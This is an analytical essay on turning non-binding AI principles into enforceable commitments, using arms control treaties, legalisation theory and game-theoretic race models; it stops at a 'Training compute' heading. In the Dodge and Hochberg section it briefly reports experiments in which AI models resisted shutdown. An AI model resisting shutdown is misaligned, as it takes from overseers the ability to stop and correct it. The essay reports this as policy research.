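# Making Non-Binding AI Principles Enforceable: Lessons from Arms Control and Other Treaty Regimes

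## What the principles say and what enforcing them would mean

AI principles are statements of how people ought to develop and use artificial intelligence. Researchers, companies and governments have issued dozens of them since the mid-2010s, and nearly all are non-binding, meaning that the signatories do not intend to create legal duties. Many set a goal without saying who must act, how anyone would check compliance, or what happens if someone acts against it. States faced the same problem much earlier in arms control (agreements to limit weapons) and in trade and environmental treaties. The successes and failures of those agreements are the best available evidence on how to turn a stated goal into a commitment with consequences for breaking it.

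The Asilomar AI Principles are among the best-known AI texts. AI researchers and scholars of economics, law, ethics and philosophy drew up the 23 principles at a meeting in Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Principle 18 reads, in full: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Such weapons pick and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. Principle 5, titled "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

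Many people endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles, but endorsement required little of them. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an archive copy of a resolution by the California legislature, reports that 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 leaders in government, industry and academia signed the principles. The resolution expresses the legislature's support for the principles as guiding values, and its only instruction is for the Chief Clerk of the Assembly to send copies to the resolution's author.

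A second text now shares the name. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles from a conference held at the same place in April 2026. Some of the wording is stricter, such as the rule that AI systems "must not initiate, authorize, or otherwise cause the use of nuclear weapons". But even this rule places the duty on the software and does not mention the government that would connect it to the weapons.

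Principle 18 of the 2017 text names no actor. It also doesn't define a race or an autonomous weapon, set a date, assign anyone to check compliance, or attach a consequence to violations. Principle 5 is a little better, since it has an actor (teams developing AI) and an action (cooperating), but it doesn't specify with whom they should cooperate, on which safety standards, or what would count as cutting a corner. The document does provide for checking elsewhere, but not in these two principles on racing. Under principle 6, AI systems should be safe "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible", and principle 8 requires that a competent human authority can audit the explanation when an AI system takes part in a judicial decision.

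Some researchers objected at the time. *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017) collects reactions to principle 18 for the Future of Life Institute, the think tank that organised the Asilomar meeting. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, was bothered that the principle "doesn't seem to have any operational form". He pointed out that a race takes two sides, and each can deny that it is racing by saying that it is only making its weapons more accurate and that all would be well if the other side relaxed. So a race can happen without either side having clearly broken the principle. Bart Selman of Cornell distinguished whether a race should be avoided from the harder question of whether it can be, and thought the principle's main value was in getting countries to talk. That is a fair defence of the document, though making it means conceding Weld's point.

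Principle 5 drew similar doubts. In Conn (2017), *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, the AI professor Susan Craw expected it to be hard to police, "except, I suppose, by people accepting the principle". The philosopher Patrick Lin answered that a culture of cooperation has to come first, and that AI researchers, who come from many fields, did not yet have one. If Lin is right, an unenforceable principle may still be useful before there is any rule to enforce.

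### Three contests called an arms race

Writers on AI use "arms race" for at least three contests. Militaries compete to field autonomous weapons. Governments, above all those of the United States and China, compete for the lead in AI as a whole, for both economic and strategic reasons. Developers compete to release the most capable model first. A footnote in Conn limits principle 18 to autonomous weapons and leaves racing between companies to principle 5. Neither principle fits the rivalry between governments well. The closest match is principle 23, under which superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

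The distinction between military and commercial racing matters because different people would have to hold back in each case, and different authorities could make them. In 2017, Toby Walsh, who had led a 2015 open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, said the military race was already under way, with "stupid AI" that could not tell combatants from civilians. Only governments can call off that race, and they have been discussing limits at the United Nations for years. On the commercial side, Conn quotes Elon Musk saying that companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor will otherwise crush them, while the psychologist Joshua Greene described cutting corners as raising the odds of a private good by raising the odds of a common harm. A national regulator can in principle change that calculation for every company in its territory, but nobody has comparable authority over states.

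Whether this competition is an "arms race" is disputed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Popular writing often invokes the American–Soviet arms race, but according to Hatz, scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not one, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a specific weapon. Many prefer "technology race", but accept that it could include an arms race in military applications. Hatz bases the claim of agreement largely on a single 2019 work by Maas, so the support for it is weaker than it sounds. Still, all 43 works use the nuclear comparison for some purpose, and reluctance to speak of an arms race counts for more when it comes from writers who find the comparison useful.

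The choice of words affects what people try to enforce. States can ban a class of weapon, or count and cap it. They cannot do the same to a technology that also runs hospitals and banks without giving up those uses, so any limit has to target a narrower activity. Hatz also describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the security dilemma of arms races with features of patent races. In that model, investment in safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Though it is only a model, this result challenges the assumption behind principle 5 that better safety standards make a race less dangerous. The phrase "arms race" also keeps spreading. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) applies it to the competition among states, international organisations and companies to write the rules for AI.

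### Binding texts and degrees of law

The first question people usually ask about such rules is whether they are legally binding. A state that ratifies a treaty accepts a duty under international law once the treaty is in force, and the other parties can treat a breach as a legal wrong. Signing comes earlier and does not usually bring the full duties. A declaration or code of conduct is not legally binding, so a government that ignores one may face political consequences but breaks no law. Csernatoni sorts AI texts in roughly this way, with the Asilomar principles under ethics and norms, the Group of Seven's Hiroshima code of conduct under voluntary codes, and the EU's AI Act among binding laws.

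The two-way split hides a good deal. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, replaced it with three dimensions, each a matter of degree and each able to vary independently of the others:

- Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds the actors, so that others can judge their conduct under the procedures of international law and often of domestic law too.
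- Precision is how narrowly a rule fixes the conduct it requires, allows or forbids.
- Delegation is the extent to which the parties have given a third party authority to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules.

Their domestic example is a statute that caps emissions of a pollutant. It ranks high on obligation, precision and delegation because it binds residents, contains a definite number, and is applied by courts and agencies. International agreements seldom rank high on all three, though the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property comes close. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, was explicitly non-binding but moderately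 precise.

In this scheme, a vague rule can still harden into a body of law if courts or agencies have the authority to work out what it means. Abbott and colleagues cite the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law, and early European competition rules as examples. Without such an authority, the rule stays vague. Abbott and colleagues also do not claim that more law is always better. Governments often choose softer forms when they disagree about the norm itself or guard their sovereignty closely, and in those cases a harder text might attract no signatories.

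### Three AI texts compared

Principle 18 is the easy case because it has no legal force, very little precision and no delegation. Its signatories were individuals, who had no power to bind a defence ministry.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a more serious candidate. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced it on 9 November 2026. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists 18 signatories: nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia).

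The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day before the Dutch list, has only six governments, without Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but ten companies, including Sakana AI, which the Dutch list lacks. It carries a note that the text remained open to new endorsements. Late signatures would explain the three extra governments on the Dutch list, but not the missing company. On 11 November Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported that Japan's prime minister had not signed. The Dutch list is the later of the two official ones and probably the better guide, but Japan's place on it is uncertain. This question would hardly arise with a treaty, because a depositary, the office that keeps the original, records every signature and ratification,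 but the Paris Call has no such office.

Copies of the Paris Call differ on whether they mention verification. The host's own copy, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch copy include "verification" among the areas in which the signatories want tangible and immediate results, but the Canadian copy omits the word. The omission makes little practical difference, since the commitments that follow do not mention verification.

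The Paris Call ranks low on obligation. The Dutch government classifies it as a diplomatic statement, and it has no provision for ratification. Its qualifiers also make it less precise. Developers promise to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that refused all outside evaluators could reply that testing was not appropriate, or that its existing arrangements did not include any, and nothing in the text would prove it wrong. The signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations but do not settle who decides what is sensitive. A shared public repository "could encompass" test protocols and results. The signatories also recognise the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements for serious incidents and of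 "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This commitment seems hard to break because it requires no specific action.

A few clauses are firmer, though none sets a deadline. Developers commit to having a shutdown mechanism for the models they control, including models still in training or used only inside the company. An outsider with access could check whether a company has one. Developers also commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and governments commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers.

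Delegation is low too, with one exception. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities. This commitment would mean a good deal in a country with demanding standards and a capable regulator, but would require nothing in a country without standards. The regulator's power comes from national law, and the Paris Call adds none. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

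The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and it is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe, the Council's 46 member states, the European Union and 11 other states negotiated it, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Early signatories included the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union; Canada and Japan followed. The convention covers the whole life cycle of AI systems and is technology-neutral so that it will not go out of date.

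The treaty therefore ranks high on obligation for states that ratify it, but it is weak on the other two dimensions. Csernatoni found the language on states' duties vague and saw no robust mechanism for reporting on compliance or for enforcement. She also found it unclear whether the treaty covers AI used for national security, which is where a race in autonomous weapons would take place. She was writing a month after the treaty opened for signature, so she could judge only the text, and practice could turn out better. But loosely worded competition law hardened because a court or agency had the authority to interpret it, and that option seems largely unavailable here.

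| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principle 18 (2017) | None | Very low | None |
| Paris Call (2026) | Low | Low, with a firmer clause on shutdown | Low, leaning on national authorities |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention (2024) | High for states that ratify | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements, and Abbott and colleagues warn against reading their table of examples as a strict ranking. The AI convention's profile matches the table's row for the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which was binding but general and partly made up of exhortations. The American–Soviet arms control treaties are in another row, with high obligation, high precision and low delegation. Like the AI convention, they had no strong international authority over them, so the difference on this scale is precision.

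### What makes a commitment enforceable

None of the three dimensions measures compliance. Abbott and colleagues left it out deliberately, because including it in the definition would make it impossible to ask whether parties comply better with more legalised agreements. Everyday usage blurs legalisation and compliance. Csernatoni calls the Convention "legally enforceable" and in the next paragraph finds that it lacks a robust enforcement mechanism. Both statements can be true, since "legally enforceable" describes the Convention's legal status, while the lack of a mechanism concerns what would happen to a state that ignored its duties.

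The second sense is the useful one for a norm against racing. A commitment is enforceable if a breach can be recognised, is likely to be discovered, and has consequences serious enough to affect whether parties comply. This has six requirements, which a ban on some type of autonomous weapon can illustrate.

Each government needs an incentive to comply, and must expect to do better by holding back than by building, at least while its rivals hold back too. The rule must be measurable, so that two honest observers would apply it to the same weapon with the same result. The parties whose conduct matters must consent. The Paris Call is clearly weak on this point because, as Stanciuc noted, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting. Compliance must also be verified by gathering and judging evidence, and even a clear rule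 may be hard to check if the difference between a permitted drone and a forbidden one lies in its software. Somebody must be willing and able to respond to a violation in a way that hurts the violator. Ministries and companies must also answer for their conduct at home to a court, a legislature or a regulator with power over them. This domestic accountability is especially important in AI because private companies build most of the leading models, and treaties bind states.

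Strength in one part does not always make up for weakness in another. Inspectors cannot find breaches of a rule that nobody can state, and even a breach that everyone sees does the violator little harm if nobody responds. Binding legal status is not one of the six parts. It can help with consent, and more so with accountability, but some rules work without it. Abbott and colleagues class technical standards as precise and non-binding, with little delegation. They observe that actors have reason to follow such coordination standards as long as they expect others to do so. A rule against racing is harder to sustain, because a developer or state may gain most by breaking it when everyone else is keeping it.

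## When keeping a promise of restraint pays

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked if he would support a pause that all his competitors were sure to join. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" to slow down together. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin with this exchange and ask why rivals keep going when they would all prefer to slow down.

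Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard explanations, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The table shows one side's payoffs in each game, using invented numbers. The rival's payoffs are the same.

| One side's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 5 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 9 | 3 |
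| Stag hunt: hold back | 5 | 0 |
| Stag hunt: race | 4 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side gets a higher payoff by racing, whether the rival shows restraint (9 instead of 5) or races (3 instead of 0). So both race and get 3, when mutual restraint would have given each 5. A promise alone doesn't change this, because each side would still gain by breaking it and knows the other would too. Restraint needs enforcement, which means increasing the penalty for a breach or reducing the gain from it.

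The stag hunt is named for hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. In this game, a side that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too (a payoff of 5 against 4), and races only if it doubts the rival. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so the parties need assurance more than penalties. A declaration without sanctions can help if it changes what each side expects. Bart Selman defended Asilomar principle 18 on the grounds that it could get countries talking, and this defence is much stronger if the race is a stag hunt.

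Which game fits AI depends largely on how dangerous the racers think AI is. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance a technology that might cause a disaster and permanently end both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, each firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for two states racing towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states expect little harm from losing control of AI, they race, especially when they are nearly level. If they expect more harm, they face a coordination problem like the stag hunt, and if they expect very great harm, both pause without needing an agreement. In another case, the leader pauses and the laggard races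 to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters and opinion polls. These are weak evidence of the views of governments, which may weigh the risks differently from people who answer polls. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. Since the game depends on each government's beliefs, two governments may be playing different games. An agreement that works only as a stag hunt will fail if one party sees a prisoner's dilemma, so it is safer to design for the prisoner's dilemma, the harder game.

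### The compliance condition

Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can sustain restraint if they interact repeatedly, because a breach today can end cooperation tomorrow. Suppose a party gets R in each period of mutual restraint, P in each period of mutual racing, and T in a period when it cheats while the other side complies, with T > R > P. The other side detects a breach with probability p at the end of the period. If it does, restraint ends for good, a punishment game theorists call a grim trigger. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the weight a party gives to the next period compared with this one.

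A party that always complies gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1−d) in total. A party that cheats once gets T now. From the next period on, it gets P forever with probability p, or R forever if nobody noticed. Cheating once is therefore worth T + d·[p·P + (1−p)·R]/(1−d). Compliance is worth at least as much when

d·p·(R−P) ≥ (1−d)·(T−R).

The left side is the expected loss from the collapse of restraint, and the right side is the immediate gain from cheating, measured on the same scale. A party that plans to cheat in every period until someone catches it faces the same condition.

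The payoffs in the table give T−R = 4 and R−P = 2. With d = 0.9, restraint holds if the chance of detection is at least about 0.22 per period, so fairly poor monitoring is enough. With d = 0.7, the required chance rises to about 0.86. A government may have a low discount factor because it is impatient or because it expects the contest to end soon. Leaders who believe the next few years will settle who leads in AI have little reason to protect later cooperation.

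If the temptation rises to T−R = 20 and d returns to 0.9, the formula requires a detection probability of 1.11, which is impossible. Even perfect monitoring can deter a gain of at most 18 in this example, because the only penalty is a return to racing and the cheater keeps what it has won. Deterrence is even harder if a single breach may win everything, because there may be no later period in which anyone can punish the winner. Verification alone cannot sustain such an agreement, so the parties must also reduce the gain from cheating or be able to stop a breach before the cheater benefits.

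### Catching a breach in time

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the leader in a race is less likely to gain a decisive advantage than people often claim, partly because rivals can attack, or threaten to attack, a project that pulls ahead. This lowers the expected prize in the paper's payoff table, so racing is no longer always the best response to what a rival does. An agreement can also shrink the prize. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement with working verification would probably be more stable because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead, assuming the verification addresses the dangers that led to the agreement.

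*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses the case where a breach must succeed before the other side reacts. Two countries pause the development of frontier AI, and either may secretly resume. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5, an open race 1.0, and a secret advance that nobody answers in time 3.2. If the other country discovers the advance in time, it resumes too, and both end up in the open race. A cheater with a 32% chance of timely discovery can expect 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. So a chance of timely discovery of about one in three is enough for deterrence. Deterrence is much easier here than in the repeated game with a large prize, because a cheater who is discovered in time doesn't get the prize.

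The same figure means that a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of succeeding, which offers little reassurance if a government miscalculates or values the prize more than its rival assumed. Gan also finds that the agreement can last only for a limited time. The leader starts six months ahead and would need to stand still for 12 months before the follower caught up. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme could run faster if it started later. After a year of pause the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years 5.7 months. Monitoring must therefore find cheating sooner, which raises its cost until it exceeds what the countries gain from cooperating. In the example this happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start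 at all. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so none of these dates is a forecast. The direction of the effect is more important, because it means that an agreement with a fixed inspection schedule gets weaker every month.

Delay is also the main problem between companies, which often use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the better of the two AI systems gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, no agreement to match the pace of safety research can last. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can sustain that pace by threatening to race if either exceeds it, but only if the lag between developing a model and revealing it is short enough. A firm that secretly speeds up gains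 a lead proportional to the lag, and its rival cannot undo that lead. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting an independent evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier models, follow their internal research. When the risk is high enough, both firms hold back however long the lag, because racing is against each firm's own interest.

The simple condition leaves out several complications, and false alarms are probably the most serious. Suppose that in each period there is a 5% chance that monitoring wrongly reports a breach and sets off the grim trigger. In the first example above, the required detection probability then rises from 22% to about 37%, because compliance no longer guarantees that a party will avoid punishment. Restraint would also last only 20 periods on average, even if nobody ever cheated. Temporary punishments would do less damage after a false alarm,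 but they would also deter less.

A third party also complicates punishment. If one of three developers cheats and the other two respond by racing, they hurt each other as well as the cheater, so each may prefer to leave the response to the other. The condition also assumes that everyone knows the payoffs, but a party that does not know whether it is ahead cannot know how much it would gain from a breach.

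### When information makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that a race can become more dangerous when rivals know more about each other. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

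A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the level of safety that is best for it given what the others do. It cuts a precaution if the better chance of winning is worth more than the added risk of winning with an unsafe system.

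More information can make disaster more likely. For two teams with full enmity and µ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both know both capabilities. A team that knows neither capability expects to gain little from a small cut in safety. When capabilities are public, two teams that are close together both have a strong reason to take risks. More competitors can also increase the danger. If no team knows any capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60%.

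Whether private or public information is safer depends on the setting. If µ and e are both 0.5, the risk is 50% with no information, 78% when each team knows only its own capability, and 67% when everyone knows everything. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) revised the result further with a model of states racing for a dangerous military technology. Information can reveal that the rivals are far apart, which makes them compete less, or that they are close, which makes them cut safety drastically. In this model, public information is on balance safer than private, except where a small lead nearly decides the race. Enmity and the gap between rivals also matter in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where a laggard in a moderately hostile contest uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

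None of this is an argument against verifying compliance. The teams in *Racing to the precipice* have no agreement to verify, and the information that harms them is about who is ahead. Inspectors could, in principle, confirm that a data centre is staying within a limit without revealing how good its owner's models are. Arms control negotiators face a similar problem, since inspections may expose military secrets.

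Faster news about compliance can also backfire, though for a different reason. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that expects to learn quickly whether its rival has stopped may wait for proof before it stops too. If both firms wait, neither stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is moderate, improving monitoring can at first prevent an early halt, then make one possible again once detection is fast enough. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster. An agreement could avoid the waiting problem by setting a single date for everyone to stop, with checks starting that day.

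### Reputation, reciprocity and retaliation

So far the only penalty for a breach has been a return to racing. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman offered a broader account in his 2008 book *How International Law Works*. According to Thompson, a political scientist at Ohio State University, Guzman assumed selfish states with no particular affection for international law and found three reasons they would still often comply. They fear that others will stop cooperating in return (reciprocity) or punish them for the violation (retaliation), and they need to look trustworthy to find partners for future agreements (reputation).

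Reciprocating a breach is usually in the other side's interest, because a state in a prisoner's dilemma prefers racing to being the only one that holds back. Retaliation, such as a trade sanction, often hurts the state that imposes it, so a violator may doubt that it will happen. Damage to a violator's reputation requires no decision to punish, but it occurs only if others learn of the breach and care about it. A state can also have a good reputation in trade and a poor one in arms control.

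Additional penalties can make an agreement hold even when it fails the simple condition. In the example with T−R = 20, suppose that a violator who is caught also suffers a one-off loss in the next period, in trade or in future partnerships. A loss of about 2.2 is enough if detection is certain, but if the chance of detection is 50%, the loss has to be about 24, which is more than the whole gain from cheating. Heavy penalties can make up for imperfect inspections if the violator believes they will be imposed.

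All this works best between two parties. *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (Opinio Juris, 2008) praises Guzman's account but doubts that any of the three reasons applies to certain multilateral treaties, and notes that reciprocity and retaliation are not particularly effective among many parties. If one of a hundred states breaks an environmental treaty, the others can hardly retaliate by polluting more without harming the states that complied. Frontier AI is a better case because a few companies in two countries do most of the leading work. But an agreement limited to those two countries would leave out others that may catch up later.

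### Are most breaches cheating?

The models assume that states calculate whether a violation will benefit them. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *On compliance* (1993), thought this assumption misleading for most treaties. They held that no empirical method can establish the general level of compliance with international agreements, so both "states usually comply" and "states cheat when it suits them" are starting assumptions. They began from the first. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous treaty language, states' limited capacity to do what they had promised, and social or economic changes beyond states' control. On this view, the best response is to treat a breach as a shared problem and offer technical help, clearer dispute procedures and more transparency. Sanctions are costly, and mostly only strong states can use them, against weak ones.

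In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance was generally high but disputed the reason. States choose which treaties to sign, and they tend to avoid those they expect to break. Downs and colleagues compared this with a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. Judging a treaty therefore requires knowing its depth, their term for how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Deeper agreements bring larger benefits but also a greater temptation to cheat. In their tariff example, the threat of only two periods of punishment can sustain a 5% tariff cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

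Some of the evidence comes from arms control. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, of 1972, froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none. The second agreement allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Japan committed serious and systematic violations of the much more ambitious Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, often in secret. One of its cruisers was 20% larger than announced. Unclear wording in the treaty explains some of these violations, but it hardly explains why Japan hid so many of them.

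Later treaties fit the argument less well. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a class of weapons, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty cut warheads by about 40%, both without strong enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that such agreements may be shallower than they look, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was disappearing. This is more convincing for the second treaty than for the first, which the two governments signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. A change in what governments want can apparently substitute for some enforcement, though negotiators cannot count on such a change.

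The two schools agree on more than their dispute suggests. Chayes and Chayes also thought that a high chance of discovery would deter deliberate violators, whether or not sanctions followed. In the compliance condition, this works only if discovery itself makes the violator lose something, as in Gan's model. Both accounts are also relevant to AI promises. Ambiguity is a real danger in a text like the Paris Call, and assistance may be what a small regulator needs most. But perfect compliance with the Paris Call's loosest promises would be very weak evidence that the same signatories would stop a profitable training run. A limit on frontier development would be deep in the sense that Downs and colleagues describe, so the record of shallow agreements is a poor guide to how much enforcement it would need.

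### The case against any AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject such limits altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, they argue that an agreement between the United States and China would restrain only the United States, because American courts and agencies would enforce it while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody enforced it in China. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and with the Soviet record in arms control. They also think China would gain from any rule that slowed the leader, because it is behind in the best models and chips.

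Dodge and Hochberg's second objection is technical: a general-purpose technology is difficult to count and cap. The same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. They consider computing time, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and engineering talent all unsuitable for inspections or ceilings. They would instead have the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and other inputs, and develop AI as fast as possible.

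The best reply starts by granting that China would cheat if it stood to gain. The compliance condition already rests on that assumption about every party, and the Cold War theorists who defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies assumed it too. A rival's trustworthiness matters less than whether others would detect its cheating in time and how they would respond. Versailles supports this reading because, by Dodge and Hochberg's own account, other governments knew of Germany's violations but lacked the will to respond. The failure was in enforcement, so anyone drafting an agreement needs to plan the response to violations as well as their detection.

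The technical objection is strong against rules on how people use a model but weaker against limits on building one. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, and Dodge and Hochberg call hardware the most visible of the inputs. Their policy also depends on knowing where those chips go. They describe chips reaching forbidden buyers through false paperwork and Chinese organisations seeking access through cloud services, and they admit that current controls have gaps. Poor tracking of chips would harm export controls as well as a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg also cite estimates that the West's hold over these inputs will last five to ten years, so denial has a time limit, as Gan's pause does.

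A slowdown need not favour the follower. In Gan's model, a leader that pauses alone loses its lead after a year, whereas a verified pause by both sides keeps the capability gap fixed. But the follower becomes better able to break out quickly as its computing power grows, so the objection that a slowdown helps the follower still partly holds.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about payoffs. Dodge and Hochberg expect the United States to stay ahead if it races, and they give little weight to a disaster that would hurt both countries, although they mention experiments in which AI models resisted shutdown. If they are right, the United States gains nothing from mutual restraint compared with racing, R−P is zero or negative, and no inspection system can make an agreement worthwhile. If the shared danger is large, as Fudenberg and Koh assume in the high-risk cases they model, racing is a bad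 choice even for the leader. Dodge and Hochberg's point about unequal enforcement at home holds in both cases. A treaty that American courts apply to American companies needs another way to reach Chinese ones, and it would have to work without the Chinese government's goodwill.

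## Turning "avoid a race" into a measurable rule

Arms control negotiators have never found a way to measure a race directly, so they have had to count things like ships or missile silos, which only roughly represented what worried them. The strength of Dodge and Hochberg's technical objection to counting AI depends on the unit being counted, and the possible units differ widely.

### Ships, silos and warheads

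After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships. The Washington Naval Treaty, which they signed with France and Italy in February 1922, turned the aim of stopping this race into limits on tonnage. The United States and the British Empire could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy could each keep 175,000 tons. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

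The treaty even had to define how to measure a ship's weight. It used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Leaving out fuel suited navies that had to cross oceans, which would otherwise have given up guns or armour to carry more fuel.

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no total for cruisers, and the main navies spent the 1920s building cruisers to those limits. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 then set totals for American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan designed torpedo boats to fit under the exemption and loaded them with so many weapons that one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in 1934.

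Nuclear negotiators had the same trouble with a different unit. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement (SALT), signed in 1972, counted launchers (silos and submarine tubes) because satellites could photograph silos but not the warheads inside missiles. Both countries then put several independently targeted warheads on each missile. The American Minuteman III carried three, and the Soviet SS-18 later carried up to ten. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s, while the number of launchers hardly changed.

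Later agreements used counting rules. The two countries signed SALT II in 1979 but never brought it into force. Under its type rule, once a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every launcher for that type counted as having them. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, and assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead even if it could carry 16 bombs. Negotiators chose this discount because bombers are slow and poorly suited to a surprise attack, but it let each side keep well over 6,000 real weapons.

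So each unit pushed competition into whatever fell just outside what was counted. The treaties still helped, because the battleship race stopped for more than a decade. But anyone proposing a unit for AI should be able to say where the effort would go next.

### Five candidate units

Researchers and companies have suggested at least five units for AI.

| Unit | What it measures | Who holds the data | Where competition would probably go |
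|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used to train a model | The developer | More efficient algorithms |
| Pretraining loss | How badly a model predicts unseen text before later training | The developer | Later stages of training |
| Capability scores | Results on a set of tests | Anyone, for released models; the developer, for unreleased ones | Abilities outside the tests |
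| Share of compute spent on capabilities | How a developer divides its computing power | The developer | Capabilities work under another label |
| Share of AI research done by AI | How far AI systems build their successors | The developer | Human approval in name only |

Nobody outside the company holds most of this data. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite. Of the five units, only test scores for released models are nearly as easy for outsiders to check.

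### Training compute

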